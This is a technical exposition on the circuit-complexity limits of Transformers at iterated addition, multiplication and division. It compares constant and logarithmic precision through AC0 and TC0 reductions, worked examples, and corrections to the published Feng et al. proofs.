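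The AC0 simulation covers only a single pass through the network, which produces one token. People usually write numbers without leading zeros, so the model would write 1000 in one case and 111 in the other, and the first token would be 1 in both. A different constant avoids this. In decimal, we can add $2 \cdot 10^m - t$ instead of $10^m - t$. For five bits, the new constant is 17, so three 1s give 20, two 1s give 19, and the first digit shows the result of the vote. The same method works in every base above 2. In binary, the first digit of a positive number is always 1, but with the constant $3 \cdot 2^m - t$ the second digit shows the result. For five bits, three 1s give 11000 and two 1s give 10111. The circuit can take the first digit as given and simulate the pass that produces the second.

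### The published reduction

Feng and colleagues use two-digit addends instead. Each input bit becomes either 0 or $p^2 - 1$, the largest two-digit number in base $p$, which is 3 in binary and 99 in decimal. They then extend the list to $k'$ numbers, where $k'$ is the smallest power of $p$ that is at least $k$. The extra $k' - k$ numbers have to add up to

$$p\,k' - (p^2 - 1)\,t ,$$

so that the total reaches $p\,k'$ exactly when the vote succeeds.

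For some $k$, two-digit numbers cannot make up this remainder, contrary to the claim in the proof. In binary with $k = 4$, we have $k' = 4$ and $t = 2$, so the remainder is $8 - 6 = 2$. But $k' - k$ is 0, so there are no extra numbers to supply the 2. The same problem occurs for $k = 6$, 7 and 8. In decimal the remainder is often negative. With $k = 10$, it is $100 - 495 = -395$, and no list of non-negative numbers adds up to that.

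The theorem still holds, because the version with a single constant works for every $k$. That version also shows that one-digit addends are enough. The task allows numbers of up to $n$ digits, so a network that solves it must also handle lists of one-digit numbers.

### Where the difficulty lies

A long list is hard to add because of the need to count the 1s in each column, not because of the carries. Given the counts, AC0 circuits can do the rest. Each count has about $\log k$ bits, so writing the bits in their proper places turns $k$ numbers into about $\log k$ numbers, as in the first step for the list of 20, and AC0 circuits can add that many.

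Barrington and Maciel use column counts to add many short numbers with majority gates. TC0 circuits can also add long lists because majority gates can do the counting. Kayal and Hegde (2015), in *Topics in Complexity Theory*, prove the same upper bound differently, using threshold gates to compute the carries for all columns in parallel.

Computing sums from counts requires NOT gates. The low bit of a count can drop from 1 to 0 when another input becomes 1, and circuits without NOT gates cannot do that. *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits* proves that constant-depth circuits of counting gates need exponential size to compute the overflow digit without NOT gates.

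AC0 circuits can add $k$ numbers if and only if $k$ is at most some fixed power of $\log N$, where $N$ is the length of the whole input. The block method works for every such power. Conversely, a circuit of depth $D$ that adds $k$ numbers can take a majority vote on nearly $k$ bits, so by Håstad's bound it needs a size of at least $2^{\Omega(k^{1/(D-1)})}$. This is polynomial in $N$ only if $k$ is at most some fixed power of $\log N$. Twenty numbers of a million digits each are within this limit, but a list in which the number of addends grows like $\sqrt{N}$ exceeds it.

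### What "super-polynomial size" asserts

Feng and colleagues report that low-precision Transformers fail at iterated addition unless their size grows super-polynomially with the input length. More precisely, Theorem 4.2 applies to networks with a fixed base, number of digits per token, number of layers and number of bits per stored value. For any polynomial $f$, there are some $n$ and $k$ for which no such network with a width below $f(n, k)$ correctly adds every list of $k$ numbers with up to $n$ digits.

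The polynomial is fixed before $n$ and $k$ are chosen, so even a width of $(nk)^{100}$ or $(nk)^{1000}$ fails for some $n$ and $k$, although the first failure may occur at a much longer list when the width is larger. Each polynomial must fail for infinitely many pairs $(n, k)$. If it failed for only finitely many, we could add a constant large enough to cover them all, and the new polynomial would contradict the theorem.

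The theorem does not give the length at which a particular network first fails. It also does not give the failure rate, since a single wrong answer among all lists of a given size counts as failure. Nor does it apply to many combinations of $n$ and $k$. For example, if $k$ is 3, some network of polynomial width succeeds for every $n$.

Håstad's bound implies that the width must grow at least as fast as $2^{k^\varepsilon}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, because the simulating circuit's size is polynomial in the width of the network and the length of the list. This is a stronger requirement than super-polynomial growth, which could be only slightly faster than every polynomial, such as $k^{\log k}$. The exponent $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of layers and bits, and is very small for realistic networks because the simulating circuits are so deep.

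### Would writing the answer differently help?

Writing the highest digit first seems an unnatural way to add, and Feng and colleagues note that reversing the digits is a common remedy for models that struggle with arithmetic. For two numbers, the reversed order does make each step simpler. Suppose a model adding 487 + 365 has already written the 2 and the 5 of 852. The tens digits, 8 + 6, add up to 14, but the model wrote 5 instead of 4, so a carry must have come in. The tens therefore added up to 15 and produced a carry of their own, and the next digit is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Each step requires only the last digit written and the input digits at two places, so the model never has to follow a carry across the whole number.

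For a long list, the reversed order fails at the first digit. Kayal and Hegde observe that the lowest bit of a sum is the parity of the addends' lowest bits. Parity is outside AC0, so a constant-precision Transformer of polynomial width cannot always get this bit right. In decimal, the last digit of the sum is odd exactly when the number of odd addends is odd, so computing that digit also means computing parity. In an odd base such as 3, the lowest digit of a sum of single bits is the number of 1s modulo 3. AC0 circuits cannot compute this remainder either, because it keeps changing for counts near $k/2$.

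A model also reads the digits it has already written, but the answer is too short for its first digits to serve as working for the rest. The sum of $k$ one-digit numbers in base $p$ is less than $pk$, so it has only about $\log_p k$ digits, and a constant-precision Transformer that writes logarithmically many tokens stays within AC0. There are fewer than $pk + 1$ possible answers, so a circuit can test all of them in parallel and keep the one whose every token matches what the network would write next. This argument applies to any order of digits. The model also cannot store intermediate results in these tokens, because each must be a correct digit of the sum.

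Another option is to change the notation. Barrington and Maciel describe signed digits, which in base 4 run from −3 to 3. Two numbers in this notation can be added without long chains of carries. The sum of the two digits in each column is split into a carry of −1, 0 or 1 and a remainder between −2 and 2. Adding the carry from the column to the right keeps the result between −3 and 3, so it never causes another carry.

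For example, adding 333 + 001 in ordinary base 4 carries a 1 through every place. With signed digits, we first add each column separately, which gives 3, 3 and 4. We write each 3 as a carry of 1 and a remainder of −1, and the 4 as a carry of 1 and a remainder of 0. Adding the carry from the column to its right turns each −1 into 0, and the leftmost carry becomes the leading 1, so the answer is 1000.

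Signed digits do not make long lists easier to add. To convert a signed-digit number back, we subtract the number formed by its negative digits from the number formed by its positive ones, and AC0 circuits can do a single subtraction. If they could add a long list in signed digits, they could also produce the ordinary sum, and from it the majority vote, which AC0 circuits cannot compute.

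## Multiplication: how a product contains a count

To multiply two long numbers by hand, we write a shifted copy of the first number for every digit of the second and add up the copies. Two $n$-digit numbers give $n$ copies, and AC0 circuits cannot compute sums that long. This alone doesn't prove that multiplication is hard, because all the copies come from the same number and some shortcut might exploit that. To rule out every shortcut, we have to show that the majority of a list of bits can be read off a product.

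### All the bits in one column

Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, read them as the decimal number 10110, and multiply it by 11111:

| Place | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 × 1 | | | | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10110 × 10 | | | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| 10110 × 100 | | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| 10110 × 1000 | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| 10110 × 10000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | | |
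| Product | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each copy sits one place further left than the one above it, so the column at place 4 contains every bit exactly once. That column's sum, the middle digit of 112332210, is the number of 1s.

With ten or more bits, carries can spoil the count. The square of 1111111111 is 1234567900987654321, whose middle digit is 0 instead of 10. Zeros between the bits prevent this. With one zero in each gap, the square of 1010101010101010101 is

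$$1\;02\;03\;04\;05\;06\;07\;08\;09\;\mathbf{10}\;09\;08\;07\;06\;05\;04\;03\;02\;01,$$

and every count has a block of two digits to itself. For $n$ bits in base $p$, blocks of slightly more than $\log_p n$ digits are wide enough. The factors are then about $n \log_p n$ digits long, and preparing them takes no computation.

Furst and colleagues used this product in 1984 to show that AC0 circuits cannot multiply. They worked in binary and read only the lowest bit of the middle block, which is the parity of the input. Their blocks have $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ bits, which is one too few to hold the count $n$ when $n$ is a power of 2. But the overflow moves upwards, so the lowest bit is still correct.

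The second factor is the same for every row of $n$ bits, so AC0 circuits cannot multiply by this number even when it is fixed in advance for each $n$.

### Products cut to their lowest digits

Feng and colleagues extend the result to Transformers in their Theorem 4.3, which has the same form as their theorem on sums. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial $f$, there are some $n$ and $l$ for which no constant-precision Transformer with that many layers and a width below $f(n, l)$ gives the lowest $l$ digits of every product of two $n$-digit numbers.

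Keeping only the lowest five digits matters because the AC0 simulation covers a single pass, which writes a single token. In the full product, 112332210, the count is the middle digit, which the model writes fifth. In the shortened answer, 32210, the model writes the count first.

In longer rows the count has several digits, and its first digit has to show the result of the vote. Feng and colleagues ensure this by appending extra 1s to the row of $k$ bits. Like the constant added to a long sum, the extra 1s make the block that holds the count start with 1 if the vote succeeds and with 0 if it fails.

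Two details of the printed proof need correcting. The factors have gaps of $\lceil \log_p n \rceil$ zeros, while the stated lengths fit gaps of $\lceil \log_p k \rceil$. Both factors also end in a gap, which shifts the product too far to the left, so even with the shorter gaps, the first digit written would be the last digit of the count instead of its first. Using the shorter gaps and dropping the final gap from one factor makes the stated value of $l$ correct.

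### The full product contains a running count

Feng and colleagues note that ordinary multiplication is the special case in which $l$ is the combined length of the two factors. Their theorem guarantees failure only for some $l$, and the proof uses an $l$ of about half the full length, so the theorem doesn't settle the case of ordinary multiplication.

The same pair of factors doesn't settle the question either, because a model that writes 112332210 from left to right can build the count one bit at a time. The first five digits, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, are the numbers of 1s among the first one, two, three, four and five bits. At the middle digit, the model has already written the count for the first four bits and only has to add the fifth. After that, the count falls by one each time a 1 drops out of the column's sum.

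AC0 circuits can therefore easily compute each block from the previous block and one input bit. By Li and colleagues' converse theorem, a constant-precision Transformer of polynomial width and enough layers can write every product of this form correctly. Starting with the lowest digit helps in the same way, because 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 is a running count from the other end. Even the cut product contains a running count when written in that order.

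Sums did not have this problem because they are too short to serve as scratch work, but a product is about as long as its two factors combined. Furst and colleagues' theorem is also unaffected, because a circuit must produce all the digits at once and cannot read its earlier output.

### Uneven gaps remove the running count

A different choice of positions extends the impossibility result to the full product, which Feng and colleagues do not treat separately. The running count appears because the bits are evenly spaced, so many pairs of positions are the same distance apart. The extension instead uses positions whose pairwise distances all differ, such as 0, 1 and 3, where the distances are 1, 2 and 3.

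Put the bits 1, 0, 1 at these positions, which gives the number 1001. For the second factor, put 1s at the mirror-image positions 3, 2 and 0, which gives 1101. The product is

$$1001 \times 1101 = 1102101 .$$

| Place | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bits in the column | third | third | second | all three | first | second | first |
| Digit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

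Only the thousands digit contains a count, and every other digit is a copy of one input bit. In general, let the bits $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ be at positions $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, let $S$ be the largest position, and let each block have $w$ digits. Then

$$\Big(\sum_i b_i\, p^{w s_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_j p^{w(S - s_j)}\Big) = \sum_{i,j} b_i\, p^{w(S + s_i - s_j)} .$$

The terms with $i = j$ all fall into block $S$ and add up to the number of 1s. Any other block receives at most one term, because no two pairs of positions have the same difference.

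Mathematicians call such a set of positions a Golomb ruler, and a simple rule produces one of polynomial length. The rule starts with 0 and repeatedly adds the smallest number that is not of the form $s_a + s_b - s_c$ for positions already chosen. This gives 0, 1, 3, 7, 12, 20 and so on. A new position $x$ repeats an old distance only if $x - s_a = s_b - s_c$, which the rule excludes. At most $(k-1)^3$ numbers are excluded when we choose the $k$-th position, so that position is at most $(k-1)^3$. The factors therefore have at most about $k^3 \log k$ digits.

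Suppose that a constant-precision Transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width could write every full product, starting with the highest digit. We again append constant 1s so that the first digit of the count shows the majority. We put one of these 1s at the highest position so that the product always has the same length. All the digits before the count are zeros or copies of single bits, so a circuit can fill them in without computing anything and then simulate the one pass that writes the first digit of the count. This would give an AC0 circuit for majority, but no such circuit exists.

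The argument also works if the model writes the lowest digit first. The digits below the count are again zeros and copies of single bits, and the next digit is the count modulo $p$, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. If a token holds several digits, we treat it as one digit in a larger base, as before.

As with sums, Håstad's bound implies that the width must grow at least as fast as $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ is smaller for products because the factors are longer.

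### Majority, sums and products are equally hard

Chandra, Stockmeyer and Vishkin (1984), in *Constant Depth Reducibility*, studied reductions that constant-depth, polynomial-size networks of AND, OR and NOT gates can carry out. They gave reductions and equivalences among common problems, including parity, sorting and integer multiplication. For majority, multiplication and iterated addition, three reductions form a circle:

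- Majority reduces to multiplication, because the middle block of a product can hold the number of 1s.
- Multiplication reduces to iterated addition, because a product is a sum of shifted copies.
- Iterated addition reduces to majority, because majority gates can count the 1s in each column and AC0 circuits can do the rest.

Circuits for any one of these problems therefore give circuits for the other two. The last reduction uses many majority gates, so the definition has to let a circuit solve the other problem as a subroutine more than once. Sorting belongs to the same group. If we sort a row of bits with the 1s first, the bit halfway along is the majority value.

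Allender's *The Division Breakthroughs* lists majority, integer multiplication and sorting as complete for TC0 under these reductions. That is, each is in TC0, and every problem in TC0 reduces to it. AC0 circuits with gates for multiplying long numbers could therefore solve everything in TC0. Parity is not complete for TC0, because AC0 circuits with parity gates cannot compute majority.

### Squares and division

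Squaring a number looks easier than multiplying two different ones, but it is not. Allender, Barrington and Hesse (2001), in *Uniform Circuits for Division*, use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2}{2}$$

to reduce multiplication to taking powers. For example, 7 × 5 is (144 − 49 − 25)/2 = 35. AC0 circuits can do the addition, the subtractions and the halving, so if they could also square, they could multiply.

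Taking powers reduces in turn to division, by an argument that Allender and colleagues credit to Beame, Cook and Hoover. For squares, a short version uses the factorisation

$$B^3 = (B - x)(B^2 + xB + x^2) + x^3 .$$

If $B$ is large enough that $x^3 < B - x$, then dividing $B^3$ by $B - x$ gives the quotient $B^2 + xB + x^2$ and the remainder $x^3$. With $x = 12$ and $B = 10{,}000$,

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 \div 9{,}988 = 100120144, \quad \text{remainder } 1728 .$$

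The last four digits of the quotient are 0144, the square of 12. AC0 circuits therefore cannot divide long numbers either, even when the dividend is a fixed power of ten.

For a Transformer that writes squares or quotients one digit at a time, we have to check again that the earlier digits don't help. Uneven gaps ensure this here too. If we join the two factors 1001 and 1101 into the single number 10010001101, its square is

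$$1002001\;\;2204202\;\;1212201 .$$

The middle part is twice the product 1102101, so its fourth digit is twice the count. The first part is the square of 1001. Each of its digits depends on at most two input bits, because the sums of two positions are all different as well. The last part is the square of 1101, which doesn't depend on the input. The quotient in the division above consists of a 1, then $x$, then $x^2$, so it adds only digits that the model could copy.

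In the other direction, division is no harder than majority, though this took much longer to establish in full. Beame, Cook and Hoover, in *Log Depth Circuits for Division and Related Problems*, gave circuits of logarithmic depth for division, powers and products of many numbers. Reif later observed that TC0 circuits could carry out the same method. To divide by $y$, it scales $y$ by a power of 2 to a number $1 - u$ between 1/2 and 1, and then uses

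$$\frac{1}{1-u} = 1 + u + u^2 + u^3 + \cdots .$$

About $n$ terms give $n$ bits of accuracy. Each power of $u$ is a product of many numbers, and multiplying them in pairs would take logarithmic depth. The circuit instead represents each number by its remainders modulo many small primes. Modulo a prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so the circuit can add exponents instead of multiplying. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. The product becomes a long sum, which TC0 circuits can compute.

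The difficult step was converting the remainders back to binary. The original method needed the product of a long list of primes, and nobody knew how to compute this product with only logarithmic memory. According to Allender, Andrew Chiu avoided this problem in a 1995 master's thesis that remained largely unknown for years. In 2001 Hesse completed the work by showing that division has TC0 circuits even under the strictest standard requirement on how easily an algorithm can describe them. *Corrigendum to "Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication"* (Hesse, Allender and Barrington, 2014) withdrew part of one corollary of the later journal paper, but not the theorem on division. The AC0 bound for Transformers allows a different network for each input length, so the circuits from the 1980s are enough for the comparison.

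### Products that stay easy

The number of shifted copies determines how hard a product is to compute. If one factor has a fixed number of digits, there is a fixed number of copies, and AC0 circuits can add them however long the other factor is. In decimal, each copy also has to be multiplied by a digit from 0 to 9, which takes at most eight additions.

The length of the shorter factor may grow slowly. Barrington and Maciel point out that adding $\log n$ numbers is enough to multiply numbers of about $\log n$ bits, and it is also enough to multiply an $n$-bit number by one of $\log n$ bits. Repeated grouping extends this to shorter factors whose length is any fixed power of $\log n$. If the shorter factor grows faster than that, the product contains the majority vote of too many bits. Multiplying a million-bit number by a 20-bit number is therefore easy, but multiplying two numbers of equal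 and growing length is not.

A long factor is easy to multiply by if nearly all its digits are 0. Multiplying 4807 by 1001 takes only two copies of 4807, since 4807 × 1001 = 4807000 + 4807. Long runs of 9s are also easy, because 4807 × 999 = 4807000 − 4807. The factor 11111 in the first example has neither form, and longer strings of 1s need more and more copies.

A product is also easy to compute if it is truncated to few enough digits. Its lowest $l$ digits depend only on the lowest $l$ digits of each factor, so a lookup table suffices when $l$ is fixed, and AC0 circuits can compute them as long as $l$ is at most a fixed power of $\log n$. Feng and colleagues end their proof by stating that the Transformer fails for any $n$ and $l$, which is a stronger claim than their theorem. For $l = 1$, the network only needs to multiply the last digits of the two factors and keep the last digit of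 the result.

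## What precision that grows with the input makes possible

Constant-precision Transformers fail at long sums and long products because both require counting. If the number of bits grows in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, a single coordinate can hold any count up to $n$, and fixed-depth Transformers can then add long lists and multiply long numbers at every length. They still can't compute anything outside TC0, because TC0 circuits can simulate them.

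### Why about log n bits are the turning point

To count the 1s in a row of $n$ bits, an attention head can give every position the weight $1/n$ and read off the average. In a fixed-point format the weight $1/n$ rounds to 0 unless there are about $\log_2 n$ bits after the binary point. Recovering the exact count takes about twice as many. With $s$ bits after the point, rounding shifts each weight by at most $2^{-s-1}$, so it shifts the average by at most $n \cdot 2^{-s-1}$. The possible averages $0, 1/n, 2/n, \ldots$ are $1/n$ apart, and the network can tell them apart if the error stays below half that gap:

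$$n \cdot 2^{-s-1} < \frac{1}{2n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2^s > n^2 .$$

For 1,000 tokens, 20 bits after the binary point are enough, plus ten before it to let the softmax denominator reach 1,000. Iterated rounding, the deciding factor at constant precision, causes little error here. Even if every addition introduces a new error, a large enough constant multiple of $\log n$ bits keeps the total of $n$ such errors below any fixed power of $1/n$.

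Extra bits help with addition only if they belong to the same number. A vector of $\log n$ one-bit coordinates holds as much information as one coordinate of $\log n$ bits, but attention adds up each coordinate separately and carries nothing from one to the next, so the sum in each one-bit coordinate still stalls. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* proves that padded Transformers whose coordinates have logarithmic precision reach TC0, while those with logarithmically many coordinates of constant precision stay in AC0.

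The narrow networks also need a compact way to name positions. The paper uses two coordinates,

$$\Big(\sqrt{1/t},\; \sqrt{1 - 1/t}\Big),$$

to point to position $t$. These vectors all have length 1, so the inner product of two of them is largest when they are the same. For neighbouring positions near $t$ it falls short of 1 by only about $1/(8t^3)$, a gap that takes about $3\log_2 t$ bits to resolve.

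Raising the precision of padded networks from logarithmic to polynomial doesn't let them compute anything more, so at fixed depth the only difference in power is between constant and growing precision. The theorems cover constant, logarithmic and polynomial precision, but not precision that grows more slowly than $\log n$.

### TC0 as the upper bound

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that TC0 circuits can simulate every Transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision. Lookup tables of depth 3 still handle the operations on one or two numbers, but the sums over positions now need majority gates. If a circuit of depth $D$ can compute such a sum, then a Transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

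$$3 + (9 + 2D)\,L .$$

Each layer contains two of these sums, one for the softmax denominator and one for the weighted values, and three tables of depth 3.

To suit the circuits, Merrill and Sabharwal define a sum of floating-point numbers by scaling each number up to an integer, adding the integers exactly, and cutting the result back to the format once at the end. The integers can be long, because an exponent with about $\log n$ bits can be as large as a power of $n$, but their length is still polynomial in $n$. TC0 circuits can add polynomially many integers of polynomial length. The simulation therefore relies on iterated addition, the same problem that the Transformer has to solve.

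In this model the whole vector at a position takes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, so the theorem covers only constant width. Li and colleagues extend the bound to polynomial width and to rounding after every addition, but only for fixed-point numbers. The sum of two fixed-point numbers is either representable or out of range, so rounding matters only at the two ends of the range. Their proof adapts a shortcut that *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* found for an automaton called GridWorld.

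A TC0 circuit can use the exact sums to work out when the running total last reached an end of the range. For example, if the format holds the integers from −3 to 3 and the inputs are 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1, the exact partial sums, starting from 0, are 0, 2, 4, 6, 5 and 4. They rise by 6, the full width of the range, so the running total must have been at its maximum of 3 when the exact sum peaked at 6. The exact sum then falls by 2 without further saturation, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1. Adding step by step with saturation gives 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which ends at the same result. The circuit can compute all the exact partial sums in parallel and then find the last stretch that spans the full range.

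With exponent bits, rounding also changes totals in the middle of the range, by amounts that depend on the total so far, and the exact sums no longer determine the result. Li and colleagues left this case open in 2024, even for a constant number of exponent bits, and the fixed-point bounds of *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* do not settle it. Chakrabarti and colleagues credit Chiang with extending the bound to polynomial precision in 2025 for sums that the machine computes exactly and rounds only once.

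The bound is also tight. Li and colleagues show that Transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomial width solve exactly the problems in TC0. A construction by Merrill and Sabharwal illustrates the connection between attention and majority gates. Its input is a circuit written as text, followed by the bits to run it on. At a gate with $m$ inputs, one head attends equally to those inputs and obtains the fraction $c/m$ that are 1. Another head computes the gate's threshold as a fraction $k/m$, and a feed-forward stage compares the two. Two layers of the Transformer evaluate one level of the circuit.

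### Adding a long list

Iterated addition is in TC0, so some logarithmic-precision Transformer of polynomial width can do it. Feng and colleagues show in their Theorem 5.2 that constant width is enough for any number of addends $k$ and digits $n$.

In base $p$, the method groups the columns into blocks of $m = \lceil \log_p k \rceil$ and treats each block as one digit in base $p^m$, which is at least $k$. Take the four binary numbers 15, 15, 13 and 11, so that $m = 2$ and the new base is 4:

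| Place | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column sum | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

1. Combine the column sums in each block. The low block gives 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 and the high block gives 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.
2. Split each result into a base-4 digit and an overflow. This gives 10 = 2 × 4 + 2 and 11 = 2 × 4 + 3.
3. Add each overflow to the next block up. From the top, the blocks now hold 2, 3 + 2 = 5, and 2.
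4. Resolve the carries. The 5 becomes 1 and sends a carry of 1 to the top block, so the answer is 312 in base 4.
5. Convert back to binary, which gives 110110, or 54.

The grouping keeps a large column sum from spilling over into many higher places. The $k$ numbers contribute at most $k(p^m - 1)$ to a block, so the overflow is less than $k$ and fits into a single digit of the next block. A digit plus an overflow is at most $2(p^m - 1)$, so the remaining carries behave as they do when adding two numbers.

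The Transformer carries out these steps in seven blocks, each with a fixed number of layers. For the sums it needs to attend to all the digits in the same block of columns. If $g$ is the number of the block it wants and $h$ the number of the block that a digit belongs to, three coordinates are enough to test for a match:

$$(-1,\; 2g,\; -g^2) \cdot (h^2,\; h,\; 1) = -(g - h)^2 .$$

The score is 0 for a match and at most −1 otherwise. Multiplying the scores by a constant times $\log n$ makes the weights of non-matching digits negligible. Attention then averages the matching digits, each multiplied by its place value within the block. In the example, the low block contains eight digits, and the average of these products is 10/8 = 1.25.

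To turn the average back into a sum, the network has to multiply by the number of digits, $t$, which it does not know yet. It marks the first digit of the block with a 1 and the others with a 0, so the average of these marks is $1/t$. Another attention step then uses the score $-(x/t - 1)^2$ to find the position whose number $x$ equals $t$, and copies $x$. The network finds the overflow in step 2 by a similar search. In the search for $t$, the closest wrong position scores only about $1/(nk)^2$ below the correct one, so the scores need a scale factor that is polynomial in $n$ and $k$, which fits into logarithmically many bits.

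Carries take little width for the same reason. The constant-precision network for adding two numbers uses up to $n$ AND gates for each carry. When precision grows with the input, a coordinate can hold the index of a digit place, so the network can find the nearest lower place that generates a carry and the nearest lower place that would stop one. A carry arrives exactly when the place that generates it is nearer than the place that would stop it.

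Two misprints in the algorithm do not affect the network. The column index in step 1 should be $im + j$ instead of $ik + j$, and the closed carry formula again has $p^m - 2$ where it should have $p^m - 1$. A more substantial gap is that the position vectors already contain each digit's place, counted from the right. When the addends differ in length, a decoder cannot determine this place as it reads a digit, because it does not yet have the digits that follow. Padding every number to $n$ digits with leading zeros solves this, because each position in the row then has a fixed place value. The TC0 result of Li and colleagues still guarantees a network for unpadded lists, but its width is polynomial instead of constant.

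Adding two numbers is the case $k = 2$, which Feng and colleagues state separately as Theorem 5.1. Each block then contains one column, so the grouping step is unnecessary.

### Multiplying two numbers

To multiply two $n$-digit numbers, the algorithm of Feng and colleagues first multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which gives $n^2$ products. It adds the products that belong to the same column and then continues as it does when adding a long list of numbers. For 47 × 86, the digit products are 42, 56, 24 and 32, and the column sums are 42, 56 + 24 = 80, and 32. Grouping the columns in pairs gives 42 + 800 = 842 for the low block and 32 for the high block. In base 100, 842 has the digit 42 and the overflow 8, so the high block becomes 32 + 8 = 40 and the product is 4042.

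The blocks have $\lceil \log_p n \rceil + 1$ columns, one more than a sum of $n$ numbers would need. Because a product of two digits can be as large as $(p-1)^2$, the extra column is needed to keep the overflow within one digit of the next block.

Theorem 5.3 gives a network of constant depth and width proportional to $n^2$ that outputs the lowest $l$ digits of the product for any $l$ up to $2n$. The network gathers all the digits at the position of the second factor's last digit, and feed-forward stages there do nearly all the computation. The $n^2$ digit products take $n^2$ units. Splitting off the overflows takes about as many, because the network has up to about $2n$ blocks and finds each overflow by comparing the block's sum with about $n$ multiples of $p^m$. The positions that write the answer then copy the digits they need.

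The following table compares the widths at fixed depth.

| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two $n$-digit numbers | proportional to $n^2$ is enough | constant |
| Adding $k$ numbers of $n$ digits | more than any polynomial | constant |
| Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers | more than any polynomial | proportional to $n^2$ is enough |

The "more than any polynomial" entries are lower bounds that apply to every network. The other entries are the sizes of particular networks, and Feng and colleagues do not prove that $n^2$ is necessary in either place. For multiplication, the result on padded networks implies that the width can be constant if the input contains enough blank tokens. "Constant" refers only to the number of coordinates, and each coordinate has more bits on longer inputs.

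### When one bit makes the difference

These theorems ignore constant factors, so they don't distinguish 4 bits of precision from 5. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove a much finer result for checking whether two strings of bits are equal. For every $p$, a Transformer with one layer, one head and one-dimensional values can compare strings of $2p - 1$ bits if it uses $p$-bit fixed-point numbers, but not if it uses $p - 1$ bits. For example, it can compare strings of 7 bits with 4-bit numbers but not with 3-bit numbers.

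In the impossibility proof, one person holds the string $y$ and another holds $z$. The output of attention is a quotient of two sums, so the first person can add up the terms that come from $y$ and send the two partial sums to the second, who adds the remaining terms and finds the answer. With $p-1$ bits per number, this message has $2p-2$ bits. There are more strings $y$ of $2p-1$ bits than there are messages, so two different strings must produce the same message, and the second person cannot tell them apart.

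The construction for $p$ bits uses both sums fully. It assumes that $y$, read as a binary number, is never larger than $z$. The numerator compares the first $p$ bits by computing

$$y_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{first}} + 1,$$

which is 1 if they are equal and at most 0 otherwise. The denominator adds the last $p-1$ bits of $z$ to those of $y$ with every bit flipped. If the two halves are equal, this gives a row of 1s, the largest number in the format. If the first halves agree but the second halves differ, the sum overflows to infinity. A feed-forward stage can recognise all these cases. The input also repeats a few bits so that no partial sum overflows too early.

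Reducing precision matters less for equality than for majority. Equality is in AC0, because a circuit can compare all pairs of bits at once and join the results with one AND gate, so constant-precision networks with enough width and layers can check it at every length. Even with one layer, more heads or wider values make up for lower precision. With $H$ heads and $d$-dimensional values, the impossibility proof applies only to strings longer than $H(d+1)p$ bits. For majority, by contrast, no polynomial increase in width is enough for a constant-precision network to compute it.

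Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why quantized models lose accuracy on tasks that resemble equality checks. Their experiments support this only loosely. They trained one-layer networks with two heads and a width of 4 in float32, then rounded them to fewer bits. For these networks, the theorem's limit on string length is $10p$, or 80 bits for INT8 and 40 bits for INT4. On 100-bit strings, the INT8 networks averaged 94% accuracy, although the theorem rules out a perfect score. On 15-bit strings, the INT4 networks averaged only 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem does not rule out a 4-bit solution at that length, so much of the INT4 loss must come from rounding weights learned at higher precision.

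### What TC0 is believed to exclude

Logarithmic precision lets the network count, but the number of layers is still fixed, so it probably can't solve problems that seem to require many sequential steps. For each problem below, Merrill and Sabharwal or Li and colleagues show that the problem is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals a certain class that contains it.

| Problem | Excluded if TC0 is smaller than |
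|---|---|
| Deciding whether $n$ rearrangements of five objects, done in order, restore the original order | NC1, the problems solved by circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected network | L, the problems solved with logarithmic memory |
| Deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | P, the problems solved in polynomial time |
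| Deciding whether some input makes a logical formula true | NP, the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time |

The rearrangement problem is the most informative example because its rule is so simple. An automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the five objects, solves it by reading the list once. But its inputs permute the states, so the constant-depth method for counter-free automata does not apply. Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC1 reduces to the rearrangement problem.

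All these exclusions rest on unproven assumptions, unlike the theorem that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. The main tool in that theorem's proof, random restrictions, does not work against majority gates, because setting most of a majority gate's inputs at random usually leaves its output dependent on the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that proving limits for encoders would be a breakthrough, because it would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of majority gates.

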